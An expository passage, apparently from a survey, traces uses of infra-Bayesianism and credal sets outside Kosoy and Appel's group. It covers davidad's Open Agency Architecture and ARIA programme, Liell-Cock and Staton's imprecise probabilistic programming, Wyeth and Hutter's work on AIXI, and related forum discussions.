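The most ambitious use of infra-Bayesianism outside the group came from David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad. In late 2022, his *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed building a formal model of the world that people could understand and check. AI systems would do much of the building, then look for a policy and prove that it was safe in the model before anyone used it in the real world.

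The proof is worth little if the model is wrong, and nobody could get every detail of the world right. Dalrymple therefore wanted the model to be infra-Bayesian, meaning a large set of models that hopefully included something close to reality. The safety guarantee would have to hold for all of them.

A commenter who tried to restate the plan thought much of the difficulty lay in choosing this set of models. If the set is too small, a dangerous policy might look safe because nobody included the model in which it does harm. If it is too large, no useful policy will pass, because the set will contain absurd worst cases, such as all the heat in a room gathering in one place. The commenter thought a toy example should show how to get the balance right, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and intended to produce one.

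In a footnote, davidad explains that "infra-Bayesian" here mostly means credal sets, which several people had discovered under different names. He thought physicalism was philosophically promising but didn't want to use it in this plan, because he expected policies based on it to fail conservative safety requirements and the computations to be harder. So he mostly wanted what Kosoy and Appel had taken from the older literature.

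In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie explained the proposal at greater length in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, with comments from Kosoy and a final check by Dalrymple. They knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and weren't sure that anyone could train an AI system on one in a reasonable amount of computing time. They also worried that experts in other fields would struggle to check a model written in a framework so few people understood. They wanted researchers to address the lack of simulations before going much further with the plan.

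They proposed building a toy infra-Bayesian "Super Mario" and then applying the same methods to electricity grids. A commenter who had studied the theory under Kosoy for six months had no idea what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could be, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Someone else suggested it meant testing the whole safety system in a video game, which is reasonable but has little to do with infra-Bayesianism specifically.

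Dalrymple's later programme at ARIA replaced this plan. Its 2024 thesis again calls for models that combine ordinary probability with Knightian uncertainty, and cites Kosoy and Appel's post on physicalism. The programme later funded Kosoy, but Dalrymple had already borrowed the idea, so the funding doesn't explain his interest.

The citation is for a kind of belief set that Kosoy and Appel call a homogeneous ultracontribution. Its members are like probability distributions, except that their probabilities can add up to less than one. The set is closed and convex, and if it contains one such distribution, it also contains every version with some of the probabilities lowered. The computer scientists Matteo Mio, Ralph Sarkis and Valeria Vignudelli had found nearly the same object while studying programs that make random choices, make choices with no probabilities attached, and sometimes never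 finish. One question in the thesis is whether the two definitions can be combined into one.

People with very different goals arrived at almost the same structure, which is a good sign for the mathematics. The similarity is weaker evidence that anyone needs infra-Bayesianism, since a computer scientist could get the structure from the other paper.

ARIA's programme is also the closest to a practical application. Its thesis suggests early demonstrations in electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. But these were ambitions in 2024, and there is no sign that any working system in these areas uses infra-Bayesian beliefs. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post thought that most of the technical effort had gone into mathematical foundations, and would have preferred small prototypes to test early whether the plan was viable.

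### Neighbouring theories

Some academic work is related to infra-Bayesianism but does not rely on it. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) lists the theory among uses of imprecise probability in machine learning. The paper is about how to combine small uncertain programs into larger ones without changing what the uncertainty means.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin, then chooses between red and green if it lands heads, or between red and blue if it lands tails. The probabilities of these choices are unknown. If one unknown factor governs both choices, green and blue always have the same overall probability. If two unrelated factors govern them, red and green could each have a probability of one half while blue has none. The usual mathematics of credal sets doesn't preserve this distinction when one rearranges a program. Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by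 giving each unknown factor a name.

Participants at an ARIA workshop in December 2023 had asked whether variable names could solve this problem, so people who knew of Kosoy and Appel's work were already discussing the question. But the solution doesn't use a-measures or any infra-Bayesian theorem.

Two years later, the same researchers had a working programming language. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) shows how to write a program with unknown probabilities and search for its best and worst results. In one example, a robot has to make two successful moves, each with a chance of success between 0.6 and 0.9. The program checks the four combinations of extreme values and calculates that the robot's chance of reaching its goal is between 0.36 and 0.81. When there are too many combinations to check, the language can use a gradient search or calculate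 rough bounds instead.

Ellsberg's urn is the introductory example for the language, which needs none of the infra-Bayesian machinery. Unlike the SPAR prototype, the language analyses an existing program and doesn't learn by acting. Still, anyone who only wants to calculate with credal sets can now do so without reading the 2020 posts.

Work on AIXI has also moved toward imprecise beliefs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) considers the fact that some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop making predictions, so their probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. For example, a hypothesis might give 0 a probability of 0.5 and 1 a probability of 0.3, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

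Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could represent ignorance instead. The hypothesis then stands for a credal set in which the probability of 0 is anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. They value each policy by its worst case over this set, and show that this gives AIXI's standard values when rewards are never negative and a reward of zero is always possible. In the worst case, the missing probability goes to futures in which the agent never receives another reward, which have the same value for AIXI as death.

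The two interpretations can lead to different actions when the lowest reward is above zero. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a dangerous one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything each time. The weight given to rewards halves at every step. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes that it will still get a reward of at least 1 per step after the predictions stop. The dangerous action is then the better choice, because always choosing it is worth 4/3.

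This has a lot in common with infra-Bayesianism, but the direct connection is slight. Wyeth and Hutter cite Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper once, thank Kosoy for discussions, and never use the word "infra-Bayesian". They also point out that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Their main tool, the Choquet integral, dates from 1954. Wyeth's forum post from April 2025 is titled *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, which suggests he reached these ideas independently.

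### Forum projects and arguments

Apparent outsiders on LessWrong often have a connection to Kosoy. Malyasova's work on mortal population games, for example, came out of Kosoy's MATS stream, so it isn't evidence that the theory spread by itself. In August 2022, several people proposed a project to test physicalism's definition of an agent. It could have connected the theory to real systems, but the tag lists no later post with results.

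Other posts are more likely to be independent. Pablo Villalobos compared infradistributions with causal abstractions, which are simplified causal models of complicated systems. Roger Dearnaley asked whether the theory could help an AI system learn human values. Cleo Nardo's essay *Uncertainty in all its flavours*, from January 2024, treats different kinds of belief as monads, structures from category theory that can describe how to combine one uncertain step with the next. For example, a belief about an election could be the set of candidates who could win, or a probability for each candidate. Infra-Bayesian beliefs fit the same scheme.

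The nLab entry on infra-Bayesianism is only a mention, since it gives no theorems or applications.

Abram Demski has used the theory mostly in arguments about what learning theory can do for AI safety. In one exchange, another researcher complained that theories of neural networks avoid making assumptions about the real world. These theories need such an assumption because a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits can also memorise the same images with random labels, which teaches it nothing that carries over to new images.

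Demski replied that infra-Bayesianism makes the plausible assumption that the world has useful partial descriptions. People and neural networks get by with models far smaller than the universe because large-scale patterns are often simple even when the details aren't. The theory's guarantee is useful if one of those descriptions would let the agent earn a decent reward. One can imagine a world where the opposite of whatever such an agent expects happens, but Demski thought ours was much less adversarial.

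The other researcher found the assumption reasonable and agreed that infra-Bayesianism might eventually help show that an AI system would keep pursuing the right goals in new situations, but didn't think the existing work had made much progress toward that. Demski was hardly an outsider either, having joined Kosoy and Appel in advertising for someone to explain the theory.
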